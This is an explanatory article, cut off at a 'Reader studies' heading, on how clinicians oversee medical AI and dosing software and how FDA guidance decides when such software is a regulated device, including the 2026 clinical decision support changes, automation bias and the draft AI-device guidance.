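# Clinician oversight of safety-critical medical AI and the FDA's guidance on software that changes

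## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop in clinical care?

"Human in the loop" usually means that a person can approve, limit, stop or correct what software does. In clinical care, that person is most often a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. The software ranges from tools that calculate insulin doses by fixed rules to artificial intelligence (AI) that has learned from data to read scans, estimate the risks of an operation or talk with patients. Hospitals and regulators count on the clinician to catch the software's mistakes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, also considers whether the clinician can check the software's advice when it decides whether it regulates the software. But the phrase covers several arrangements that give the clinician very different chances of preventing harm.

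Suppose a 68-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes is about to start long-acting insulin. She weighs 70 kilograms (154 pounds), but someone has typed 154 into the field for kilograms. The dosing software starts patients at 0.2 units per kilogram a day, so it recommends 31 units instead of 14.

### Four arrangements with one name

Approval of each output requires a clinician to accept a recommendation before it takes effect. A nurse sees the 31 units on a screen, next to the latest glucose readings, before drawing up the insulin, and can still prevent an error by noticing it then. But many people with type 2 diabetes take 31 units or more, so the dose looks ordinary to anyone who hasn't checked the patient's weight.

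Two hospital dosing programs, Glucommander and EndoTool, work this way. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for Glucommander, the clinician gives all insulin by hand and may accept, modify or disregard each recommendation. EndoTool's FDA-cleared instructions (FDA, 2026) likewise leave the final dose decision to the health professional. Most writers on the subject also use "human in the loop" in this sense. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) reports that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before acting on them. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) summarizes criticism of the approach by the law professor W. Nicholson Price II, who uses the phrase in the same way.

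A doctor can instead set limits in advance and let the software act within them, as with UpDoc, a phone app for adults with type 2 diabetes. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc, the clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting the dose and the target glucose range. The app then collects the patient's readings and tells her how much insulin to take. The doctor sees the plan before the first dose and can look at her data later, but does not see each new dose before she injects it. A maximum of 20 units would stop our patient's 31-unit dose, but a maximum that the doctor had calculated from the same wrong weight would not. A limit also won't catch a dose that is within bounds but wrong for that day, for example because she has a stomach bug and isn't eating, unless the doctor included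 a rule for it.

People use the term "human in the loop" loosely. For example, *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, a client alert about UpDoc from the law firm McGuireWoods, stresses "human-in-the-loop" requirements but also gives carrying out physician-defined protocols as an example of autonomous AI action. Both descriptions fit because a human wrote the rules but nobody approves the dose.

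With supervision and power to stop, the software acts while a person watches and can intervene. In automated insulin delivery, an algorithm keeps adjusting the dose from an insulin pump using readings from a glucose sensor. The sensor gives a reading every one to five minutes, whereas ward staff typically do a finger-stick test three to five times a day, according to *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* (Olsen, Spanakis and colleagues, 2026). The nurse sees the glucose trace and alarms after the pump has acted. If someone entered the wrong weight when setting up the pump and it delivers too much insulin, the nurse can suspend it and give sugar. Suspending the pump stops further insulin delivery, but the insulin already under the skin keeps working. The supervisor may also be the patient. Olsen and colleagues advise continuing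 a patient's own system in hospital if the patient can safely manage it, and reassessing that ability at every contact.

This arrangement is not necessarily worse than approval of each output, even though nobody approves the doses. In three randomized trials in hospital patients that Olsen and colleagues review, automated delivery raised the share of time that glucose stayed in the target range by 20 to 30 percentage points, compared with injections or the patients' usual treatment. An algorithm that corrects itself every few minutes can undo small errors faster than a nurse who checks four times a day. But it can't detect that its sensor is wrong, which is one reason hospitals keep using finger-stick tests alongside it.

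The last arrangement is review after the fact, in which a person checks some or all outputs once they have taken effect. A trial in Italian-style weekly rounds would be one thing;

 

[Correction: strike the unfinished sentence above that begins "A trial in Italian-style"; it was a drafting slip with no source behind it. The paragraph continues here.]

*Efficacy of telemedicine on glycaemic control in nursing home residents* reports a trial in which specialists reviewed residents' glucose profiles once a week and adjusted their insulin remotely. No software set the doses, but the timing is the same. A weekly reviewer sees more than the bedside nurse does, because they have a whole week of results. By then, our patient would have had several doses of 31 units, and the reviewer could only prevent the next one. But someone who later reviews many records together may notice that one clinic keeps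 entering weights in pounds.

### Why doses and operations are safety-critical

A task is safety-critical when a failure in it can seriously injure or kill someone. Insulin is a standard example of a high-alert medication, which the Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* defines as a drug with a heightened risk of significant harm when people use it in error. Pharmacy Times' *Stay Aware of Common High-Alert Medications* (2024) notes that such drugs often have a narrow therapeutic index, meaning that the dose that helps is close to the dose that harms. The glucose goals that Olsen and colleagues set for hospital patients, mostly on expert opinion, give an idea of the margin. They allow levels above 10.0 millimoles per liter (180 mg/dl) for up to a quarter of the time, but allow no time below 3.9 (70 mg/dl).

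The harm can also happen quickly. An overdose of rapid-acting insulin can leave a patient confused or unconscious within hours, and clinicians cannot remove the insulin from the body.

Outside emergencies, a surgeon usually has days or weeks to decide whether to operate, so time pressure is seldom the problem. But a mistake can't be corrected the way a clinician can adjust the next dose of a drug. A surgeon cannot put back a healthy organ, and a patient who forgoes surgery because the software was wrong may lose the chance of a cure. Reviewing the decision afterward might help later patients, but to protect this patient, a clinician has to check the software's recommendation before anyone acts on it.

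The FDA also considers urgency, reasoning that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have enough time to examine the basis of the software's advice. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) contrasts software that estimates the risk of death in the year after a lung transplant, for use in planning, with software that predicts death during surgery from near real-time measurements. The agency keeps its regulatory focus on the second.

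### What a reviewer needs

Even a clinician who is in the right place at the right time may be unable to catch an AI's error. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarizes a commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, who name four requirements for oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists more abstract requirements. An overseer must have an action available that would avert the risk (causal power), know when and how to act (epistemic access), be able to carry the action out (self-control) and want to do so (fitting intentions).

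To check the 31-unit dose, the nurse needs a minute or two and a screen that shows the weight used in the calculation, because the nurse couldn't spot the mistake from the dose alone. To be competent to judge the dose, the nurse also has to know roughly what a 70-kilogram woman should start on and something about how the program goes wrong.

Authority to refuse is harder to assess, because a clinician can have it on paper and still face extra work and legal risk for using it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a benign cyst when an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. To override the tool, the doctor must document and justify the decision, reassure the patient, and risk liability for a delayed diagnosis if the tool turns out to be right. Accepting the tool's advice is easier, even though it may lead to a needless biopsy.

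A clinician also needs a usable alternative in order to refuse a recommendation. One condition in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* is that the clinician can proceed safely when the system is unavailable. Our nurse would need a written dosing protocol or a pharmacist available by phone. Without either, rejecting the 31 units leaves the patient with no insulin and the nurse under pressure to return to the system's recommendation.

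These conditions rest more on argument than on measurement, and experiments are needed to show how often clinicians follow wrong advice. But the conditions do help resolve a disagreement about how much protection a human in the loop gives. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) considers decision support that passes through a clinician generally less risky than fully autonomous systems, though it also warns against relying on clinician oversight alone. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, call the arrangement more symbolic reassurance than protection, partly because clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from seriously questioning the output. AMIA's ranking is reasonable where the reviewer has time, information and a real option to refuse. Where those are missing, Abulibdeh and colleagues' description is more accurate. A hospital can find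 out which description fits by documenting what *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* calls for: who reviews, when, with what information, with what power to override, and how they record the review.

### Devices, classes and routes to market

In US law, a device is a product that is intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease and falls under FDA device regulation. Software can be a device on its own, depending on its intended use. A general-purpose spreadsheet is not a device, but software that does the same arithmetic can be one if it is sold for setting insulin doses. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded decision-support software for clinicians from the definition if it meets four criteria, one of which concerns the clinician's ability to review the basis of the advice.

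The FDA sorts devices by risk. Class I is for low-risk products such as tongue depressors, which need only meet general controls such as registration, good manufacturing practice and truthful labeling. Class II is for moderate-risk products, which may also have to meet special controls such as specific performance tests. Class III is for high-risk products such as implanted pacemakers. Glucommander, EndoTool and UpDoc are all in class II, under the same regulation, although its title refers to lung-function calculators.

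There are three main routes to market, although many class I products are exempt from all of them. The most common is 510(k) clearance, for which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. De Novo classification is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. Once the FDA grants it, the device can serve as a predicate for later products. Premarket approval, normally for class III devices, is the most demanding route because the maker has to show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

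When a clinician reads "FDA-cleared" on a product, it may mean only that the new version is close enough to an older one, not that a trial showed patients do better with it. EndoTool's cloud version, for example, had an earlier EndoTool as its predicate, the product it was compared with for clearance. According to the maker's summary in the FDA file, equivalence rested on bench testing, and no clinical study was required.

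### How much weight an FDA document carries

Statutes bind everyone, and so do the regulations the FDA issues under them. Only Congress can change a statute. Final guidance is not binding. It describes the agency's current thinking, and the FDA explains that the word "should" in guidance marks a recommendation. A company may take another approach if it satisfies the law, though most would rather follow the guidance than argue for an alternative. Guidance can also change quickly. The FDA issued its decision-support guidance on January 6, 2026, and replaced it with a corrected version on January 29.

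The FDA publishes draft guidance as a proposal for comment before it settles its view, and a discussion paper comes earlier still. The agency's web page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The page also leaves open whether the ideas in the paper would need new legal powers. Rules may take a long time to follow. According to a law firm's alert, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the key guidance documents came only years later.

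### Locked and adaptive models

A locked model stays the same until its maker issues a new version. An adaptive model keeps learning from new data after release, so the same patient details could produce one recommendation in March and another in June. Software can adjust a patient's dose and still be locked. Glucommander, for example, recommends a new dose as glucose readings come in, but it follows fixed rules, so identical inputs and settings give identical answers. An adaptive model is harder for clinicians to check, because a nurse who has learned where it tends to go wrong may find that it now goes wrong somewhere else. Locked software raises the same difficulty at each update. A maker can get some updates authorized ahead of time through a predetermined change control plan, a list of future changes that the FDA reviews together with the device.

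## When does a clinician's ability to review advice keep software outside FDA regulation?

The rules on changing medical software apply only if the software is a device in the first place. For clinical decision support (CDS), that can depend on whether a clinician is able to check the advice, under the exclusion that the Cures Act added as section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section takes five kinds of software out of the legal definition of a device. Four are mostly office, record-keeping and wellness software. The fifth, in paragraph (1)(E), is CDS that meets four criteria, which the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* sets out in dense language. In plainer words:

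1. The maker does not intend the software to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. The maker intends it to display, analyze or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. The maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
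4. The maker intends it to enable that professional to independently review the basis for the recommendations, and does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

Software that meets all four criteria is non-device CDS, and its maker can sell it without submitting it to the FDA. Software for a medical purpose that fails one criterion normally remains a device. The criteria apply to each function of a product separately, so a hospital's records system can contain both a drug-interaction checker that the FDA doesn't regulate and a sepsis alarm that it does. When the FDA assesses the alarm's safety, it may still consider how the checker affects the alarm.

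A clinician's ability to review the advice matters only under criterion 4, so it can't keep software outside FDA regulation if the software fails one of the other criteria. For example, an AI tool that analyzes a medical scan is a device, even though a radiologist can look at the same scan and is well placed to notice the tool's mistakes.

The FDA has issued guidance on how it interprets the criteria. It published drafts in 2017 and 2019 and a final version in September 2022, then loosened that version in January 2026. Later that month, it issued a correction that made only a minor deletion.

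### What goes in and what comes out

Criterion 1 concerns the software's inputs. In the FDA's examples, a program meets this criterion if it analyzes laboratory glucose results and a prediabetes diagnosis from a patient's record, then lists next steps such as a referral to a specialist. A program fails if it analyzes readings from a continuous glucose monitor every 30 minutes to warn the clinician of low glucose. The FDA counts a single laboratory result as medical information but repeated sensor readings as a "pattern."

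The agency gives no number of readings at which one becomes the other. In its examples, software can stay outside regulation if it interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry, but not if it interprets hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings. In a 2022 webinar, Brendan O'Leary of the FDA suggested thinking of a hallway conversation. One clinician might well tell another that a patient's blood pressure is rising, but wouldn't normally go through hundreds of measurements.

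Criterion 2 also concerns inputs and requires information whose relevance to the patient's care is well established. One of the FDA's examples is software that drafts a summary with a diagnostic recommendation from a radiologist's written findings. It meets criterion 2 if it relies on clinical guidelines. It fails if nobody can verify that its information comes from well-understood and accepted sources, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, the slides two FDA officials presented at a public town hall in March (Faruq and Deoras, 2026).

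In 2022 the FDA defined information about a patient as only what clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, an analysis on an FDA law blog, complain that nobody could tell what that covered. They welcome the new text, under which information can qualify even if clinicians don't commonly discuss it. Covington notes that the FDA still hasn't addressed tools that rely on new kinds of data or proprietary algorithms.

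Criterion 3 requires the software's output to go to a health care professional and to inform that person's judgment without replacing or directing it. The FDA defines health care professionals broadly enough to include pharmacists, social workers and technologists, but recommendations to patients or caregivers don't qualify. An app like UpDoc, which tells patients how much insulin to take, therefore can't be non-device CDS, no matter how much the doctor can see.

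Software that gives a prioritized list of treatments for a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, meets criterion 3. Software that analyzes a patient's information and sounds an alarm when it detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, fails criterion 3 because the FDA regards the alarm as a specific diagnostic output or directive. It also fails criterion 4 because the clinician has to act quickly.

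### When the software offers only one option

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), software that gave a single specific output failed criterion 3. The FDA reasoned that a clinician who sees one answer is more likely to accept it without considering other information than a clinician who sees several. When asked in the 2022 webinar how many options a list needed, Jessica Paulsen of the FDA said that the agency doesn't specify a number and that a couple might be enough. Covington points out that the rule against single outputs was awkward for developers, who seemed to need a list even where only one option was medically right.

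The 2026 guidance addresses that problem without changing the rule. Software that gives a single specific recommendation still fails criterion 3 and is still a device, even when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate. But in that case, if the software meets the other three criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against it, a policy known as enforcement discretion. At the March town hall, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials said that such software fails criterion 3.

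Some law firms' summaries blur the distinction between software that is not a device and device software for which the FDA exercises enforcement discretion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* says that software with a singular recommendation "can be considered non-device CDS." Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) presents several of the FDA's enforcement-discretion examples as software that "could satisfy Criterion 3." The summaries by Covington and by Gonzalez and Newberger describe the policy correctly.

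Non-device status and enforcement discretion have the same immediate result for a developer, but non-device status is more secure. The U.S. Code lets the FDA bring non-device CDS back under regulation only if it finds that using the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The agency must publish that finding with its evidence, allow at least 30 days for comment and issue a final order. By contrast, Gonzalez and Newberger observe that the FDA can withdraw enforcement discretion if it sees the need. It would do so by revising its guidance, and it revised that guidance in January 2026 without asking for comments first.

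The discretion is also narrow. If guidelines support three drugs and the software names only the one it ranks highest, the policy as worded doesn't apply, because more than one option is clinically appropriate. The FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate," so developers have to judge for themselves which options qualify.

One of the new examples is hard to reconcile with the general rule. Under the 2022 guidance, software that identified a specific chemotherapy drug from a patient's diagnosis and biopsy failed criterion 3. Under the 2026 guidance, software that uses the same information to show the doctor that a patient belongs to the population for which the FDA approved a chemotherapy drug meets criterion 3 outright. The distinction seems to be that the software in the 2026 example matches the patient to a drug's label and leaves open whether to prescribe it, though a busy oncologist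 might see little difference between the two outputs.

### Risk scores and the next 24 hours

A risk score is also a single output. In 2022 the FDA stated that software giving a risk probability or score for a specific disease failed criterion 3. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, a law firm's alert from that October, pointed out an odd result. Software could use a woman's family history, earlier mammogram results and status for BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, to suggest that her doctor consider more frequent mammograms without being a device, but it would become a device if it gave the doctor her risk as a number.

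The 2022 rule was less strict in practice than on paper because the FDA already had a separate policy of not regulating simple calculators that clinicians routinely use. Paulsen said these could include risk scores from clinical guidelines.

The 2026 guidance drops the statement about risk scores and treats them like other single outputs. Its main example is software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. This software fails criterion 3, but the FDA exercises enforcement discretion. The FDA doesn't do so if the software predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours. Aneesh Deoras of the FDA explained at the town hall that the 24-hour version also fails criterion 4, because the clinician doesn't have enough time to consider the basis of the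 prediction.

If a long-term score looks surprisingly high at a routine visit, the doctor can check whether the blood pressure reading was typical for the patient, repeat the blood test and discuss treatment at the next appointment. But a doctor who receives a warning about the next 24 hours has to decide now whether to send the patient to the hospital.

But Deoras added that software predicting harm within 24 hours doesn't necessarily fail criterion 4. In the 2022 webinar, Mark Sendak of Duke asked about training an algorithm to predict further ahead, so that clinicians would have time to read the relevant literature before deciding. O'Leary replied that the FDA had set no single limit because it depends on the condition and the setting. Gonzalez and Newberger still find it unclear which prediction windows need FDA review.

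The rest of the guidance helps only partly. The FDA counts software that predicts hospitalization for heart failure from daily readings as time-critical, but doesn't mention a time window. But Deoras told the town hall that neither an alert nor an acute care setting automatically makes software a device. Developers are safest starting with how long the clinician can reasonably take to decide, which may be quite different from how far ahead the software predicts.

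### What the maker has to disclose

The FDA recommends that, to satisfy criterion 4, makers disclose four kinds of information in the software or its labeling. One example that passes is software for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung condition. It uses a patient's age and average daily steps to suggest follow-up options such as an office visit, a breathing test or a chest scan.

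The maker should state what the software is for, which professionals should use it and for which patients. In the COPD example, the use is not urgent, and the FDA expects the clinician to have enough time and training to assess the studies behind the advice.

The maker should also identify the inputs and explain how to obtain them, why they are relevant and what quality the data must have. For the COPD software, the clinician sees the patient's age, the average number of steps, the date of the measurement and how the software collects it. A clinician who knows the inputs can notice a wrong one, such as a weight entered in pounds instead of kilograms.

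The developer should also describe in plain language how it built and tested the algorithm. The description should cover the general approach, such as statistical modeling, an expert panel or machine learning, and the results of validation studies. It should also describe the underlying data, so that clinicians can judge whether the people in it resemble their own patients. The FDA wants clinicians to be able to tell whether the developer used separate data for building and testing the algorithm, because an algorithm can do well on the cases it learned from and badly on new ones.

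Unlike the others, the fourth kind of disclosure is specific to each patient, and includes any missing, corrupted or unexpected data. The COPD software shows the patient's activity next to that of similar people in its database, and flags limitations such as missing days or step counts that vary a lot. A doctor who sees that a week is missing can ask whether the patient was ill or just left the tracker at home.

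In 2026 the FDA added that makers should avoid information overload by putting the information most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available as appropriate. It also repeated that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their product meets criterion 4. When asked at the town hall what such a test should look like, Deoras said the FDA had no specific recommendations but might request usability information where a product's status was in doubt.

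### A mammogram tool that fails only on disclosure

One of the FDA's examples of a device fails criterion 4 only because of information the developer leaves out. The software analyzes a woman's medical record, including the findings in her latest mammogram report, and gives her doctor a list of follow-up options after her annual mammogram. It passes criterion 1 because it works from the radiologist's report, not the image. Its inputs are medical information, its output is a list for a professional, and the decision isn't urgent. The developer trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. It describes the software's purpose, users, patient population and outputs, and summarizes the software's performance using later cancer detection rates.

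The FDA finds three gaps in the information the doctor gets. The doctor can't tell what information the software takes from the medical record or the radiologist's report. The maker gives no details about whether the development and validation data were independent or how the cases were spread across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups. The doctor also can't find out which variables most influenced the recommendations.

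Suppose the patient has dense breasts, which make cancers harder to see on a mammogram, and the software's list doesn't include an extra ultrasound scan. The software may have factored in her breast density and calculated that a scan would add little. It may also have missed the density in the report, or been trained on data from too few women like her. The doctor can still order the scan, but can't review the basis of the advice, because the list would look the same in each case.

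The maker could turn this device into non-device CDS by supplying the missing information, without changing the algorithm. The maker would have to describe the validation results, so a careful doctor could notice poor performance, but the FDA sets no minimum performance under criterion 4. A mediocre algorithm with good documentation could therefore go on sale without FDA review, even if it is less accurate than one that remains a device because of poor documentation.

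Developers have objected to disclosure. King & Spalding used the same mammogram example, which was already in the 2022 guidance, to argue that makers might have to reveal the "secret sauce" of proprietary algorithms. The firm expected some to feel forced to seek FDA review instead, because that process protects trade secrets better. In 2026 the FDA softened its request for the algorithm's logic or methods, and it now recommends a summary of the general approach at a level of detail that suits the user. But it kept the mammogram example and the demand for details about the data, which suggests that the standard has relaxed less than the wording.

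O'Leary said in 2022 that even algorithms based on deep neural networks can meet the criteria, and Deoras said in 2026 that software using a large language model may do so if it sufficiently enables review. O'Leary said makers could describe how they trained an algorithm and on which populations. Neither official explained how a maker would show which variables influenced a particular answer from such a model. The mammogram example seems to require this information, which is probably the hardest item to provide.

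### Automation bias and urgent decisions

The FDA excludes urgent uses both because there is little time to read disclosures and because of automation bias, which it defines as people's propensity to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system. This bias can lead a clinician to follow incorrect advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the software gave no prompt (an error of omission). According to the FDA, urgency increases the bias because the user can't adequately consider other information.

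Even a complete explanation on the screen would not make the sepsis alarm satisfy criterion 4, because a nurse who hears it may have to call a doctor and start treatment before there is time to examine how the software weighed the patient's temperature and blood tests. The FDA regulates the alarm as a device rather than prohibiting it, so that the patient's protection doesn't depend entirely on the nurse.

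In 2022 the FDA discussed automation bias mainly under criterion 3 and said that urgency and a single output make it worse. In 2026 it moved the discussion to criterion 4 and kept only the point about urgency. (Arnold & Porter's summary wrongly reports that the FDA removed the discussion altogether.) The FDA still holds that a single specific output fails criterion 3, but it no longer supports that rule by saying that a single output worsens automation bias.

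The move changes little in practice. Gonzalez and Newberger note that software for urgent decisions was already a device, so failing another criterion doesn't change its status. The FDA had excluded urgent uses under criterion 4 in 2022.

Cooley objects that the FDA supports its concern with a single 2004 paper, published by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics before smartphones were common. Cooley adds that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work. The paper, by M. L. Cummings, is about automation bias in time-critical decision support, so it is at least relevant to the claim the FDA now cites it for. The FDA would have a stronger case if it cited existing experiments with clinicians, which can show how large the effect is in medicine. Doctors' experience with urgent decisions doesn't answer the FDA's point either, because an experienced doctor with two minutes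 still can't read a validation study.

A more serious difficulty is that criterion 4 addresses only the half of the FDA's own definition that concerns errors of commission. A clinician who can review the basis of a recommendation has some chance of avoiding such an error, but when the software omits a recommendation, there is nothing to review. For example, the FDA treats software that reminds doctors about breast cancer screening as non-device CDS if it discloses its basis. A doctor who has come to depend on those reminders may overlook a patient for whom none appears, and the explanations attached to other patients' reminders won't help the doctor notice the omission.

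### Has the FDA gone beyond the statute?

The main legal objection is that the FDA regulates software that Congress exempted. King & Spalding raised this objection to the 2022 guidance. The statute requires only that software support or provide recommendations to a professional. It contains no rule against single options, risk scores or urgent decisions, and the firm argued that the FDA had in effect made new rules by adding these restrictions. The firm encouraged companies to consider a challenge in court. Covington reports that the chairman of the Senate's health committee was among the critics, and that the FDA appeared to rely heavily on the plural in "recommendations."

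The FDA's position is strongest on urgency. Criterion 4 requires that software enable a professional to review the basis of the advice, and an explanation arguably doesn't do that if the professional has no time to read it. The U.S. Code also requires the agency to consider whether there is a "reasonable opportunity" for review when it decides whether to bring exempt software back under regulation. This shows that Congress cared about the opportunity to review. But a critic can reply that Congress put the question in a procedure with public comment and a finding of likely serious harm, and that the FDA avoids this procedure by reading urgency into criterion 4.

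The FDA's argument is weaker on single recommendations. A single recommendation is still a recommendation in ordinary English. The agency's best reply is that a specific directive replaces the clinician's judgment, while the statute refers to supporting it. But a doctor can reject one suggestion as easily as three if its basis is clear. Enforcement discretion makes the dispute less pressing for many developers, but the dispute remains unresolved because the FDA has kept its reading of the statute.

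FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the January changes as a way to cut unnecessary regulation, but others worry that the agency has become too permissive. Gonzalez and Newberger think that the FDA has at times been too cautious about low-risk software, yet they ask whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. They point to risk scores and likely diagnoses, which could harm patients if nobody has properly validated them. Software getting the new discretion must still meet criterion 4, so its maker should describe the validation results, but the FDA doesn't check those results before sale.

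The FDA changed the guidance without first inviting comments, which Arnold & Porter notes it normally has to do before making major changes. The firm says the changes are large enough to raise the question of whether opponents could sue, but also that the FDA may have skipped the comment period because it didn't regard them as major.

### Enabling review is not the same as reviewing

Under Criterion 4, the maker must intend the software to enable independent review and must not intend the clinician to rely primarily on it. None of the U.S. Code's criteria depends on whether clinicians actually review the advice. If every doctor in a clinic accepted the COPD software's first suggestion without reading the explanation, the software would still be non-device CDS on the face of the statute.

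The FDA's guidance brings the test somewhat closer to practice. The agency considers whether users will have time and training, and it may ask about usability. But clinicians who have the opportunity to review advice can easily skip the review. O'Leary said in the 2022 webinar that the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine and is not really involved in clinicians' initial training. A maker does not need the agency's agreement that its product is exempt, though officials say it can ask for a determination.

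The law exempts the software from FDA regulation partly because a clinician can check its advice. That reason can disappear without the FDA noticing. If the clinician doesn't check, a mistake can reach the patient without the FDA having reviewed the software or the clinician having reviewed the recommendation.

There are still good reasons to write the law this way. A maker needs to know whether its software is a device before selling it, when there is no record yet of how clinicians use it. Clinicians may review the same program's advice carefully in one clinic and not at all in another, and it would be strange if the program were a device in only one of them. Doctors have also long used textbooks and printed guidelines without the FDA checking how closely they read them. But software applies the general advice to a particular patient, which saves the doctor work but also removes a step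 at which the doctor would have had to think about whether the advice fits.

Disclosure can be useful even if few clinicians read it. A hospital committee can study the validation data once, before the hospital buys the software, and reject a mammogram tool whose developers tested it on too few women with dense breasts. This is more realistic than expecting each doctor to look up the validation data between appointments. But the committee can't check each patient's data, so the clinician using the software that day still has to notice if someone enters the wrong weight or a week of step counts is missing.

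## What must the maker of a regulated AI device show about the clinicians who use it?

When software is a regulated device, the FDA can ask its maker for evidence about how clinicians will use it, including tests with real users. Software outside FDA regulation only has to make a clinician's review possible. The FDA's guidance document *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes most fully what the agency looks for, covering what makers should submit and how they should manage a device over its lifetime.

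That guidance, which the FDA issued on January 7, 2025, is still a draft. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, for documents the agency will publish if resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the final version moved up to the top priorities for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

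Every page of the draft is labeled "Not for Implementation," but it is a good guide to what reviewers ask for because the FDA based it on its experience reviewing AI devices. It also restates some binding rules, such as the requirement that a prescription device's labeling enable a licensed practitioner to use it safely.

### Describing the clinician's part

The FDA wants the maker to describe the intended users, including their qualifications, the training they will get and the setting they work in. The maker should also explain what leads a clinician to use the software, what the clinician does with the output, and how much the device automates compared with current care. For an insulin program, the maker might explain that nurses used to calculate the dose from a written protocol, which made them look at the patient's weight, and that the program now gives them the dose already calculated.

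If a hospital can change the threshold for an alarm, the maker should also explain who makes that choice, how clinicians can tell which setting is in use and how it might affect their decisions. Otherwise, a nurse who doesn't know that the threshold has been raised could wrongly assume a patient is fine because no alarm has sounded.

The maker should show reviewers the interface, for example in screenshots or a video, with sample reports that cover the range of likely results. The labeling should explain what the output means, how to use it, how much the device automates, how well it performs in different groups of patients, and its known limitations. In one of the FDA's examples, the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. A doctor who knows this can be more skeptical when the software suggests that form. The list may change because the FDA asked for comments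 on what users should be told, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA offers new draft guidance to developers of AI-enabled medical devices*.

### Misunderstanding as a hazard

The FDA asks makers to assess both the risk that the software will be wrong and the risk that a user will misread a correct output. It acknowledges that users may not be able to verify a recommendation easily, particularly one from a deep neural network. It expects this to be harder when users have little training in interpreting such models, when the situation is urgent, when no biological mechanism explains the output, and when updates change the model, for example under a predetermined change control plan.

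Some software counts as a device because clinicians can't check the basis of its advice. The FDA would be inconsistent if it then assumed, without evidence, that those clinicians would catch the software's mistakes.

According to the draft, a maker may not be able to control a significant clinical risk just by telling users about it. Visual explanations, such as a colored overlay showing which part of a scan influenced the result, can seriously mislead people if badly designed, so the FDA recommends testing them with the intended users. Criterion 4, by contrast, requires no such test of non-device software.

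### Judging the clinician and the software together

The FDA has supported testing clinicians and software together since October 2021, when it published ten principles of good machine learning practice with the Canadian and British regulators. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) released its own version in January 2025, and the FDA's *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* now directs readers to it.

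Principle 7 of IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) concerns the "human-AI team." Under it, developers should assess the device in its intended setting and workflow, and consider users' expertise, their understanding of the output and its limitations, the potential for overreliance, and foreseeable misuse. The principle does not specify a test or a pass mark. The British regulator MHRA built on the same principle in *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024).

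In its draft, the FDA uses the principle to decide which evidence matters most. If a device works largely on its own, the agency may put more weight on the accuracy of the software alone. If a clinician interprets the output and makes the decision, the agency may ask whether that clinician does at least as well with the device as without it. Some devices need both kinds of evidence.

### Standalone accuracy

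In a standalone test, the maker runs the software on cases for which it has the best available answer, often from a panel of specialists, and counts how often the software's output matches it. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software clears. The FDA wants makers to set passing scores before the test and to report the statistical uncertainty. The test cases should generally come from different clinics than the training data, and the agency says three or more US sites in different regions may be appropriate.

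A standalone result can still overstate a device's accuracy. The FDA imagines two phone apps that use the same model to detect a skin disease, one of which rejects more photographs as poor quality. If the rejected photographs are actually difficult cases, that app will appear more accurate even though its diagnoses are no better. The FDA recommends that makers also calculate the result as if the software had got every rejected case wrong. Suppose an app accepts 100 photographs, diagnoses 90 of them correctly, and rejects another 25. Its accuracy is 90% if the rejected photographs are excluded and 72% if they are counted as errors.

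Standalone testing can establish how often a clinician will face a wrong output. It reveals nothing about what the clinician will do with it.

### Reader studies

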